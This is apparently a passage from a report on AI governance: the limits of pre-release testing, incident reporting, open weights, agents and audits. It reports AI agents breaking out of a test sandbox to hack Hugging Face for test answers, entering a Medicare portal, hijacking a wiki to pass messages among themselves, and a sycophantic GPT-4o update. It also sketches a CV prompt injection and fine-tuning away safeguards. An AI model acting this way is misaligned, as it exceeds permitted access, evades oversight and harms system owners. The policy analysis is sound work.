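In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had given some testers less than a week to check its o3 model, compared with six months for GPT-4. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months.

Before Anthropic made an early version of Mythos Preview widely available to its staff, it set aside 24 hours to check whether the model might damage internal systems. It had never arranged such a review before, so even one day was an improvement. A day is enough time to run thousands of automated tests, but not enough for experts to study the surprising results and design new tests.

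### Capability gained after the tests

A thorough test can go out of date even if the model doesn't change. In *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) argue that testing before release works less well as more of a product's ability comes from outside the underlying model. Nine of the paper's eleven authors work at Google DeepMind and two at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute. They distinguish three sources of such gains in ability.

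**Inference gain** comes from using more computing power when the model answers, by letting it reason for longer or combining many attempts. With one such technique, a four-billion-parameter Qwen model performed as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. A criminal who can't get past a proprietary model's safeguards may therefore get similar results by giving an open-weight model more computing power.

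**Systems gain** is the capability added by the software around a model, such as tools, elaborate prompts or several agents working together. Google's Big Sleep, which combined a language model with a code browser and a debugger, was the first agent of its kind to discover a zero-day. In autumn 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex attack system around Anthropic's Claude Code. Most products built on a model add nothing dangerous, but the developer can't predict which ones will. Others can easily copy a successful design once it is published.

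**Asset gain** comes from combining a model with something its developer does not have, such as classified data on weapons, undisclosed software flaws or specialised equipment. The evidence is indirect. Goemans and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Davidson and colleagues, in which specialised data could improve performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute would. People outside government cannot easily check whether classified data would do the same. Few people hold such assets, so fewer potential attackers could make this gain.

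Goemans and colleagues expect further gains from putting models into robots, from models that keep learning after release, and from interactions among many AI systems. A model that keeps learning would be especially difficult for testers, because it could lose its safety training while in use.

#### The proposed remedies

The paper would keep testing models but change the question. Instead of looking for the absolute limit of a model's abilities, testers would estimate what somebody with given resources could get out of it in a given time. Developers would also test again when a new technique appears. The other remedies involve more companies:

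| Remedy | What it involves | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Partnerships | Developers share methods with rivals, outside testers and security agencies | Results from secret assets are hard to generalise |
| Forecasting | Developers predict how much ability later techniques will add | Works better for inference than for software or secret assets |
| System governance | Makers of unusually capable products test them too | Somebody has to find these makers among thousands |
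| Entity governance | Rules cover a company's safety staff and procedures | Can become box-ticking, and misses much open-weight use |
| Agent governance | Agents get identities and limits on access, and evaluators test them in groups | Tests of one model miss how agents interact |
| Cloud governance | Cloud companies look for signs of dangerous use | Privacy, cost and encrypted work |
| Societal resilience | Others make attacks harder, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA | Limits the damage when other measures fail, but does not replace them |

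#### Two objections

One objection is that the underlying model still limits what a system built on it can do. Big Sleep and other examples used models at or near the frontier, so on this view, testing those models remains the best way to control risk. Goemans and colleagues largely accept this and recommend adding to model testing rather than replacing it. They reply that as ordinary models improve, more people can reach a dangerous level of capability, even if the most extreme abilities remain limited to frontier models.

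Critics might also call the alternatives premature, since cloud monitoring may be unlawful and a patchwork of new rules would overstretch regulators. The paper argues that waiting until model testing has clearly failed would leave no replacement ready.

The second reply is weaker than the first, because the paper doesn't rank its remedies and a regulator with a small staff can't pursue them all. Google would also benefit from sharing responsibility with the companies that build on its models, although cloud governance would add to its duties. The new question for testers seems the most useful proposal. A developer could adopt it immediately, and readers of a result such as "a skilled person with $10,000 could not do this in a month" would know when to stop relying on it.

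### Is safety a property of the model?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raised a more basic objection in their 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property*, arguing that whether an output is harmful usually depends on information the model doesn't have. A request for a polite email about an unpaid invoice doesn't show whether the person asking is an accountant or a fraudster. The email becomes dangerous when somebody adds a malicious link and sends it to a victim.

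If so, a developer must either train the model to refuse anything a criminal might use, which would make it useless for much honest work, or let these requests through. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that defences belong mainly outside the model, for example in email filters that can check the link and the sender's address. They wanted red-teaming to focus on what new things attackers could do with a model, so that society has time to prepare.

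This argument is convincing for fraud, disinformation and most of the harms in earlier sections. The CV-ranking tool is a clear example, because the same model can be fair with one prompt and discriminatory with another.

The usual reply is that some capabilities are dangerous in almost any context and depend mainly on the model. Before 2026, an ordinary criminal could not use the available models, with just a prompt and a few tools, to find a series of unknown flaws in a modern browser. He might be able to do so with Astra or Mythos Preview if they had no safeguards. Email filters would not help against such flaws, and software companies need time to repair them. Some outputs, such as sexual images of children, are also harmful no matter who asks for them.

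A test before release can find a dangerous capability in a model, but it can't certify the model as safe. The capability belongs largely to the model, while the risk also depends on who can use it and how well others have prepared. A hospital's security team, for example, needs the same hacking ability as criminals to find flaws before they do, which is why Anthropic and OpenAI gave selected defenders more access than everybody else.

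### Should internal use count as release?

Models can be dangerous before customers get access to them, although all of the above assumes otherwise. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems while OpenAI was running a hacking evaluation. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) notes that a research model OpenAI used only internally had the broadest confirmed role. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI has since deactivated an unreleased model that played a key part.

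Developers also use new models intensively before the public can. Anthropic reported that its staff relied heavily on Mythos Preview for coding and generating data while most customers had no access to it. If such a model inserted a hidden fault into the company's code or corrupted its safety research, the damage could affect every later product.

It is unclear whether the EU AI Act covers models that companies use only internally. Its duties for general-purpose models begin when a provider places a model on the EU market. A recital excludes models used purely for internal processes, but only if those processes are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. Andrš argues that companies cannot assume that in-house models fall outside the Act. A model that writes much of the code for a commercial chatbot is arguably essential to that product.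 California's law is more explicit. It requires large frontier developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

The main argument against treating internal use as release is that it would be impractical. A model can't be tested without running it, so no developer could follow a rule that required a full evaluation before any use. Researchers also create many experimental versions that they discard within days, and reporting on each would slow down safety work as well as product development.

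A rule could instead depend on what the developer lets the model access. A version confined to an isolated computer would need few checks. A version that can run code, reach the internet or edit the company's software would first have to pass behavioural tests and work under monitoring. OpenAI has moved in this direction. After the breach it paused some training for two weeks, and it now requires Astra models to pass an alignment evaluation and go through a period of restricted use before most staff can use them as coding agents. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered.

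That is expensive, and a company under competitive pressure may be tempted to cut it. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that, days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic had insisted its own safety measures were strong enough that it didn't need to slow down. A model with internet access can harm outsiders even if nobody has bought it, so the law should count that access as a form of release.

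### What a passed test entitles a developer to say

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, tested without its production safeguards, never attacked either of two planted targets while attempting some of the hardest problems in one hacking benchmark. This result doesn't show that Astra will respect every limit its users set, and OpenAI warns against that reading in the system card. In another test, the same model bypassed 19% of the barriers.

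The result is still informative because GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the targets more than half the time. Passing a test that no model had ever failed would be much weaker evidence, since the test might be unable to detect the problem. Developers could make their claims more useful by always reporting such a comparison, the number of attempts, the tools and computing power allowed, how long the testers had, and whether the model showed signs of recognising the test.

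Testing can show that a model has a dangerous ability more conclusively than it can rule that ability out. A model that has broken into a well-defended browser clearly has the ability to do so, but one that fails may succeed next month with better software. A developer should therefore treat a pass as provisional and name the changes that would require a new test, such as a new tool, a much larger computing budget or a published technique that improves similar models.

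The retailer with the CV tool learns very little from this testing. A model can pass every test for weapons, hacking and deception and still rank older applicants too low, because those tests don't cover selecting warehouse staff.

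## How are models governed after release?

Regulators of physical products have long treated approval as provisional. Manufacturers must show that a product meets the rules, monitor it for faults after sale, and have it reviewed again if they change it substantially. The AI Act applies the same cycle to high-risk systems, so the builder of a CV-ranking tool must monitor it in use and repeat the conformity assessment after a substantial modification.

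This works as long as the manufacturer controls the product. A builder that rents a language model might not control when the model changes, and a developer that has published its model's parameters can't take them back.

### Planned changes to medical devices

A manufacturer normally needs a new review from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. Software that learns from data improves through retraining, and reviewing every new version separately would slow this down. In December 2022, Congress therefore allowed the FDA to approve some changes in advance through a "predetermined change control plan".

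Under guidance the FDA finalised in December 2024, a manufacturer's plan for changing an AI device should describe each change, include a protocol for making and testing it, and assess its benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, provided each one passes the tests in the protocol. The device must keep its intended use, and the changes should be limited in number and specific enough to test.

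Suppose a company sells software that detects fractures in X-rays and plans to retrain it every year on images from new scanners. Its protocol requires each version to find at least 92% of fractures overall and 90% in every age group. The next version finds 95% overall but only 87% in patients over 80. The company can't release it under the plan, even though it is better on average.

The plan suits this product because the company chooses the data, does the retraining and has correct answers to test against. Another company might sell a device that checks a patient's notes for dangerous drug combinations and warns the doctor, using a language model rented from a supplier. That company can't describe the next change to the model, because the supplier decides what to change and may explain little of it. Retraining on new scanner images also has a narrow aim, whereas a new language model may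 process every part of the notes differently.

The company could still use much of the method. It could stay on one model version, list "replacing the model" as a planned change, and run every test again before switching. The FDA would probably not find this description specific enough. A harder problem arises if the supplier retires the old version and the replacement fails the tests, because the company then has no model it can lawfully use. It could negotiate longer support, or run an open-weight model on its own computers, where nobody else can change it.

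The AI Act leaves room for a similar plan, because a change covered by the first conformity assessment doesn't count as a substantial modification. The builder of the CV tool could therefore state in advance that it will replace the model from time to time, and commit to repeating its accuracy and name-swap tests with fixed pass marks. Since a large name-swap test costs a few hundred dollars, this seems better than fully reassessing the tool after every update or not reassessing it at all.

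### An update that passed its tests

Such a plan catches only the faults its tests cover. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT for most users. Users soon noticed that the model praised almost anything they wrote. In one widely shared example, it congratulated someone who claimed to have stopped taking medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

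OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) why an update had made its model more flattering. It had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and this had weakened another signal that kept flattery in check. The standard tests before release looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

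The trial was unlikely to reveal this problem because people often enjoy flattery. OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' approval and then used that approval to check the result. The update would also have passed under a change control plan built on the same tests. The testers' unease was better evidence than the scores, and OpenAI has since promised to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the scores are good.

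OpenAI could at least correct the mistake within days, because everyone used the model through its servers. It also chose to explain what had happened, but reporting rules exist because a company might prefer not to.

### Who must report what, and how fast?

In July 2025, only China and the EU required companies to report incidents involving general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California and New York have since passed their own reporting requirements in SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which also impose other duties on frontier developers.

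The AI Act's definition of a serious incident covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights (DLA Piper, 2025). Discrimination by a hiring tool could fall under the last category.

| Rule | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system, to national authorities | 15 days, or 10 for a death and two for disrupted infrastructure |
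| AI Act, Article 55 | Provider of a model with systemic risk, to the AI Office | "Without undue delay" |
| Code of Practice | The same providers, if they have signed | Two to 15 days, depending on the harm; five for a serious cybersecurity breach |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developer, to the Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Frontier developer, to the state | 72 hours |

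The deadlines also start at different moments. Those in the code start when a company learns that its model was involved. New York's 72 hours start when the company determines that an incident has occurred (Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*). A short deadline therefore does little to speed up reporting if a company takes weeks to reach that conclusion.

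New York, California and Illinois all use the same definition of a "critical safety incident". *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, ranging from a bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

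### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The company had told law enforcement but didn't know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

At first, OpenAI didn't know that its own models were behind the attack either. Willison (2026) reconstructed the events in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, using a talk that OpenAI gave in August. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI. Three days later, it identified a breach of its own research systems. On 20 July, it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials it had found during the investigation, but Hugging Face had already cancelled them because the attacker had used them. OpenAI then realised that its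 models were the attacker and said so publicly the next day.

OpenAI (2026) said its security team discovered the activity internally. Willison's timeline supports this for the breach of OpenAI's own systems, but the victim supplied the link to Hugging Face. Under the code, the five-day deadline would have run from 20 July.

OpenAI probably had to report the break-in in Europe. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, consider it reportable under the AI Act and note that OpenAI did tell the AI Office, but they warn that future incidents may not be reportable. One weakness is that Article 55 applies only to models on the EU market. The break-in involved both GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model. If the research model had acted alone, OpenAI could have argued that it didn't have to report the incident.

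*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California decided the case did not meet SB 53's threshold. Arnold and Llerena show why a developer could reach the same conclusion. Nobody was injured. The models broke out of a test environment to find the answers to a hacking test, but public accounts don't show whether they tried to hide this, so it is unclear whether they deceived anyone. It is harder still to argue that the break-in demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A developer would need a full investigation to settle these questions, but a report is meant to start that investigation.

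In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen its AI safety law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). In November, the state's attorney general sued the company, alleging that a lack of safeguards had led to the hack (LAist, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026). California can therefore sue a developer over an incident that the law did not require the developer to report.

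### The Medicare portal

The Australian case went much more slowly. In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent, which had been researching medical spending, gained access to a portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives these dates, mostly from documents tabled in parliament:

| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
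|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the flaw | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office has learned of it | 92 |

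OpenAI sent the email to an inbox meant for security tips from the public, which staff checked once a day. The agency first contacted OpenAI for details on 22 September, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026). Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not mention the breach when they met earlier that month. OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation first, but accepted that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

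The harm was small. Marles told reporters that the agent reached public and non-public files, but that these held aggregate statistics and no individual's medical data (Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable*, 2026). He still called the delay "utterly unacceptable", and a taskforce is examining whether the breach was illegal.

A legal deadline would have shortened only part of this delay. Counted from 12 August, California's 15-day deadline would have brought the report forward by two weeks, and the code's five-day deadline by more than three weeks. Neither would have shortened the 54 days before 12 August, because OpenAI found the breach only when it reviewed billions of training and evaluation runs after the Hugging Face incident. None of the rules in the table requires a developer to notify the organisation whose system its agent has entered.

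### What should trigger a report?

Both cases suggest that the American definition applies too late. US rules for medical devices are stricter, since a manufacturer must report a malfunction that hurt nobody if a recurrence would be likely to cause death or serious injury. Arnold and Llerena similarly want unexpected behaviour, dangerous capabilities and security failures reported before anyone is harmed, including those involving unreleased models. They also want more detailed reports, because the state laws require only a few basic facts.

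The EU has the same gap when a model misbehaves without causing clear harm. OpenAI's agents took over a disused German wiki for two months and wrote about 18,000 posts there, using it to pass messages to one another. Outside researchers discovered this, and OpenAI later sent the Commission a report. But The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that no deadline clearly applies when a model does something nobody intended and causes no measurable damage. In another case, RubyGems, the company filed no formal report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026).

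The main difficulty with a wider reporting rule is the number of reports. If one in every million runs did something unexpected, a billion runs would produce 1,000 reports, and officials would struggle to find the serious ones. Arnold and Llerena suggest periodic reports for less urgent events, with the option of combining and anonymising them.

A simpler trigger for urgent reports would be an agent's entry into a system that its operator had no permission to use. A developer can establish this without deciding whether the model was deceptive or what the event implies about catastrophic risk. This trigger would have covered the Hugging Face and Medicare incidents, and probably the wiki incident. The developer should have to notify the system's owner as well as the regulator. Victims also need a way to report incidents, because they may find out first. California's SB 53 already requires a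 reporting channel open to any member of the public, according to the California Legislature's summary.

### When the maker can't withdraw the model

OpenAI could deactivate the research model involved in the break-in. The maker of an open-weight model can't deactivate copies that people have downloaded. It also can't see how people use those copies, so it learns of an incident only if somebody reports it.

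The EU exempts open models from its documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk. The Commission says the licence must let anyone use, change and share the model without paying, so licences that allow only research or exclude companies with very many users don't qualify. The maker of an open model with systemic risk has the same duties to monitor risks and report incidents as OpenAI, and will find them harder to meet.

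#### Removing the safeguards

A user who has a model's parameters can retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests. Lermen and colleagues (2023) did this to the largest version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200, with little effect on its general abilities.

Developers may be able to make safeguards harder to remove by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues (2025) filtered out text relevant to biological threats and found that the resulting models resisted substantial later training on it. The models could still use such information when somebody supplied it in the prompt. Filtering is also less suited to hacking than to knowledge of pathogens, because hacking relies on the same programming skills that make a model useful.

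#### How far behind are they?

Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that in December 2026 the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. In October, Epoch AI had put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

If that gap holds, an open-weight model with hacking abilities like those of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, could appear around March or April 2027. Nobody could then limit its strongest abilities to selected defenders. The estimate is rough, because the gap may widen and the developer may not publish the model. But it gives software companies some idea of how long they have to repair the flaws that today's closed models can find.

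#### The case for openness

The Hugging Face incident is also an argument for open models. The company first asked Anthropic's models to analyse the attack records, but they refused because the records contained real attack commands. It then used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, as Tom's Hardware reported. Access programmes for trusted defenders can reduce the risk that safeguards block the victim of an attack, and OpenAI added Hugging Face to its programme afterwards, but a victim that isn't already enrolled may lose time.

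Defenders of open models cite other benefits. A hospital can run one without sending patients' records to another company, and researchers can study its internal calculations. An open model also stays the same until its user changes it, which would help the maker of the drug-warning device. In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the president, found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act.

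That advice was reasonable for the models of 2024, and it still is for most open models, which add little to what a criminal can already do. It is less convincing for a model with near-frontier abilities in hacking or biology, because a government that waits for evidence of harm can't reverse the release. The developer can't monitor or withdraw such a model as it could a hosted one, so it has to rely on tests before release. It should run those tests with the model's safeguards removed, since somebody will remove them, and publish the model only if the results are acceptable.

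### Agents and the AI Act

Some control over a hosted model also disappears when somebody turns it into an agent. Suppose the retailer replaces its CV-ranking tool with a hiring agent that reads applications, looks up applicants online, books interviews and sends rejections. One company made the model, another built the agent, and two more provide the search tool and the calendar. The retailer supplies the personnel files and gives the agent permission to send email.

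An applicant hides an instruction in her CV, and the retailer's AI agent emails her the other candidates' details. The model's maker could have trained it to resist such instructions better, the agent's builder could have separated the CVs from the email tool, and the retailer could have denied the agent permission to email files. Each could reasonably say that another was better placed to prevent the leak.

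Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that the AI Act fits such products poorly. In their reading, it assumes that a system has clear boundaries when it enters use, that its risks then stay fairly stable, and that lawmakers can divide responsibility between distinct roles. They find that its measures of performance, such as accuracy, don't describe an agent well. A simple calculation shows the difficulty. If the hiring agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and filling a post takes 30 steps, its chance of making no mistake is:

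0.99^30 = 74%

A provider could truthfully advertise 99% accuracy for an agent that makes an error in a quarter of its assignments. Gardhouse and colleagues also doubt that the Act's rules on human oversight suit a product designed to work largely without people. They don't think that requiring companies to disclose more to one another solves the problem of divided responsibility.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) examines the AI Act alongside British rules on online platforms and finance, and data protection law. Reed and colleagues start from the idea that regulators hold a company responsible because it can foresee and control risks. The user of an agent sets its goal, but the agent chooses how to reach it, and the companies upstream hold much of the knowledge about how it might fail. Reed and colleagues would keep the company that uses the agent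 primarily responsible, and add duties for the others according to their knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. Microsoft, which sells AI agents to businesses, helped fund the research.

These criticisms apply less to an agent with a single job that the Act lists as high-risk. The hiring agent is high-risk because of what it does, regardless of its design, so its builder must still assess the risks and test it. The Act fits less well when an office assistant with access to email, files and payments receives a hiring task among many others. Gardhouse and colleagues note that agents are not necessarily high-risk, and tools added later can give them abilities that nobody tested.

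### Singapore's advice to deployers

Singapore has tried to address this through the organisations that use agents. In January 2026, its Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which covers agents that an organisation builds as well as those it buys.

It asks deployers to decide which tasks suit an agent and to limit its tools, data and independence before they switch it on. Each agent should have an identity, so the organisation can trace what it did and who authorised it. A named person should remain accountable, and people should approve important steps, especially irreversible ones. Deployers should also test the agent's whole sequence of actions, introduce it gradually, monitor it afterwards and train the staff who work with it.

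For the retailer, this would mean letting the agent read CVs but not other personnel files, and write only to the applicant concerned, using approved templates. The hidden instruction would then have much less effect, even if the model obeyed it.

The advice on approvals is also realistic about people's time. If the agent takes 40 actions for each of 2,000 applicants, and a reviewer needs ten seconds to check one action, checking all 80,000 would take 222 hours. Checking only the final decision on each applicant would take under six hours at the same speed. The retailer could then spend longer on each decision, which would help because a reviewer who approves a rejection every ten seconds is unlikely to catch many mistakes.

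Limits on access do not always hold. OpenAI gave its models no direct internet access during the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in, but they found a way around this. Those models were unusually capable and ran without some of their normal safeguards, so a hiring agent is much less likely to get around its limits. Still, the case shows why the framework includes monitoring as well as limits.

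The framework's main weakness is that it relies on the deployer's skill. A large bank can restrict an agent's permissions and monitor its actions, but a shop with six employees will probably keep the default settings. The builder should therefore make the defaults restrictive, so that an agent can't send email or spend money until someone turns those permissions on.

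## Who checks the developers, and with what powers?

Most of what the public knows about a foundation model's safety comes from the company that sells it. Investors have long had the same problem with company accounts, which managers write about their own performance. The usual solution is an audit, in which an independent expert examines the evidence behind the accounts and reports whether they are reliable.

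### What makes a financial audit work

Financial audits rely on agreed standards, access, independence and liability. Accounting rules set out, for example, when a retailer may count a sale as revenue, so two auditors who read the same contract should reach the same answer. The auditor has a right to see the retailer's ledgers and can ask its bank to confirm the balance. The auditor may not own shares in the retailer. Investors may be able to sue an auditor that carelessly approves false accounts.

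Independence is the hardest of these to secure, since the company pays its own auditor. In 2000, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal the next year. Congress responded in 2002 by banning auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit and creating a public board to inspect audit firms.

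Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a stronger remedy in Gujarat, India, where factories chose and paid private auditors to measure their pollution. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central pool and had other people repeat some measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

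Foundation models meet the four conditions only in part:

| Condition | Company accounts | Foundation models |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed standards | Detailed accounting and auditing rules | Few. Developers write their own safety frameworks and set their own thresholds |
| Access | A legal right to records and explanations | A legal right for the EU's regulator. Other evaluators mostly depend on the developer's consent |
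| Independence | Bans on shareholdings and most consulting, but the client pays | Similar bans in some new laws and bills, but the client still pays |
| Liability | Investors can sue, and regulators can bar an auditor | Largely untested |

The lack of standards matters most. A financial auditor mainly checks records of past events, while an AI auditor may have to judge whether a model could help somebody build a weapon next year. Without an agreed limit on risk, the auditor can only check whether the developer kept its own promises, so a developer could get a better report by promising less.

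### Three audits for one CV tool

Mökander, Schuett and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing large language models*, divide auditing into three types. A governance audit examines the company that develops the model, including its procedures, incentives and division of responsibilities. A model audit tests the model before release for qualities such as accuracy, robustness and how easily somebody could extract its training data. An application audit checks that a product built on the model has a lawful purpose that fits the model's intended uses, then measures the product's effects on people before and after launch.

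| Audit | Access needed | What it could catch in the CV example |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | Staff, internal documents and training records | The maker has no procedure for investigating bias that builders report |
| Model | The model's parameters and training data | The model rates older people lower, or obeys instructions hidden in a document |
| Application | The tool's inputs and outputs, plus public documents | The builder's prompt prefers "recent graduates", or the tool shortlists too few older applicants |

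An application auditor could discover, without seeing the model's parameters, that the tool ranks older applicants too low, but might not know whether the model or the prompt is the cause. Mökander and colleagues therefore want each audit to inform the others. The model auditor would tell the application auditor about known weaknesses, and the model's maker would receive reports of problems found in products. The governance auditor would check that the maker acted on them.

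They consider discrimination easiest to assess in an application audit, which examines a particular product, because what counts as unjust depends on context and local law. Yet they would make only governance and model audits compulsory and use application audits more selectively. Lawmakers would have to specifically require application audits for hiring, as New York City did with its bias audits.

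The scheme also needs updating because it places the model audit after pretraining and before anyone adapts the model. Bone and colleagues found that post-training made models less favourable to older applicants. An audit of the earlier version would miss this, so the audit should cover the version that customers will use.

Mökander and colleagues leave open who should do the auditing. They want auditors to work closely with developers, who have much of the necessary expertise, and acknowledge that this raises doubts about independence.

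### The EU's AI Office

The AI Office has had the power to enforce the EU's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes three powers that build on one another:

- **Information requests (Article 91).** The office can demand technical documents, summaries of training data and safety reports.
- **Evaluations (Article 92).** If that information is insufficient, or the scientific panel warns of a systemic risk, the office can test the model itself or appoint independent experts. It can demand access to the model, including source code.
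- **Corrective measures (Article 93).** The office can require a provider to comply with its duties or reduce a risk. In the most serious cases it can restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

Before an evaluation or a corrective measure, the office may open a "structured dialogue" with the company. If the company offers to deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. Competition regulators settle many cases this way. Settling is quicker than litigation, but a vague commitment would achieve little.

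The maximum fine is 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the fixed sum sets the limit only for companies with turnover below €500 million. Article 101 of the Act applies the same maximum to withholding information or access, although Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% for these.

A legal right of access should speed up evaluations. Anthropic launched Mythos Preview in April 2026, when the office could not yet compel anyone to cooperate. The Commission did not confirm an agreement to access the model until 1 June, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026).

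#### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office expected providers to have already drafted their documentation and either signed the Code of Practice or found another way to comply. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their Article 55 duties. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, describes the office's approach before August as very cooperative.

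Christoph had argued in May that early, routine requests would expose gaps before they became accepted practice. There seems to have been no fine by early December, but that doesn't show the office is timid. The Commission gained similar powers over the largest online platforms in August 2023 and opened a case against X within months, but did not fine the company until December 2025.

The office has also opened separate channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on another company's model. The builder of the CV tool could use the third if the model's developer refused to supply the required documentation. Whistleblowers may be even more valuable, because officials can't request a hidden test result until they know it exists.

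#### Too few people

The office's main weakness is its small size. Christoph describes the unit for models with systemic risk as small, and says even fewer outside experts could evaluate such models. He cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended having at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

The Digital Omnibus adds to the office's workload. As Christoph explained while lawmakers were still negotiating it, the amendment gives the office exclusive supervision of AI systems whose provider also made the underlying model, and of AI systems built into very large online platforms. If OpenAI sold its own CV-ranking tool, the office would supervise both the tool and the model, which makes sense because a fault could lie in either.

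The CV tool in the example runs on a licensed model, so a national authority would supervise it. If that authority suspected that the model caused an age bias, it could ask the AI Office to obtain the information it needed. An applicant's complaint might therefore pass through two regulators before reaching the company that could correct the model.

### State laws in the United States

American states have mainly required developers to publish their plans. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. If they make a material change to the framework, they must publish their reasons within 30 days. Frontier developers of any size must also publish a transparency report with each new frontier model. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, now follows much the same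 template, as does a newer Illinois law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

These laws make a voluntary promise legally binding. A developer can still weaken its framework, but it can't quietly ignore the one it has published.

SB 53 also protects employees who report a catastrophic danger, but only if their job is to assess or manage the most serious risks. Large developers must give them an anonymous internal channel for these reports. An engineer on another team who reported a problem would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. New York's act doesn't seem to contain whistleblower protections, so employees there would also depend on general state law.

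#### Illinois adds an auditor

New York's legislature originally passed an audit requirement too, but it was dropped during months of negotiations in which industry had a heavy influence, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). Illinois kept one in the law it enacted in July 2026. From January 2028, frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an independent third-party auditor every year (Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026)). The auditor must have suitable experience and access to all necessary materials (DLA Piper, 2026).

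That does much to secure access and independence, but little to establish an agreed standard. The auditor checks whether the developer followed its own framework, which is easier to do if the framework is lax.

The penalties are also small for companies of this size. Illinois can fine them up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $1 million on compute about every 13 minutes. Bad publicity or the loss of a large customer would probably hurt more than a fine.

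### Washington's voluntary checks

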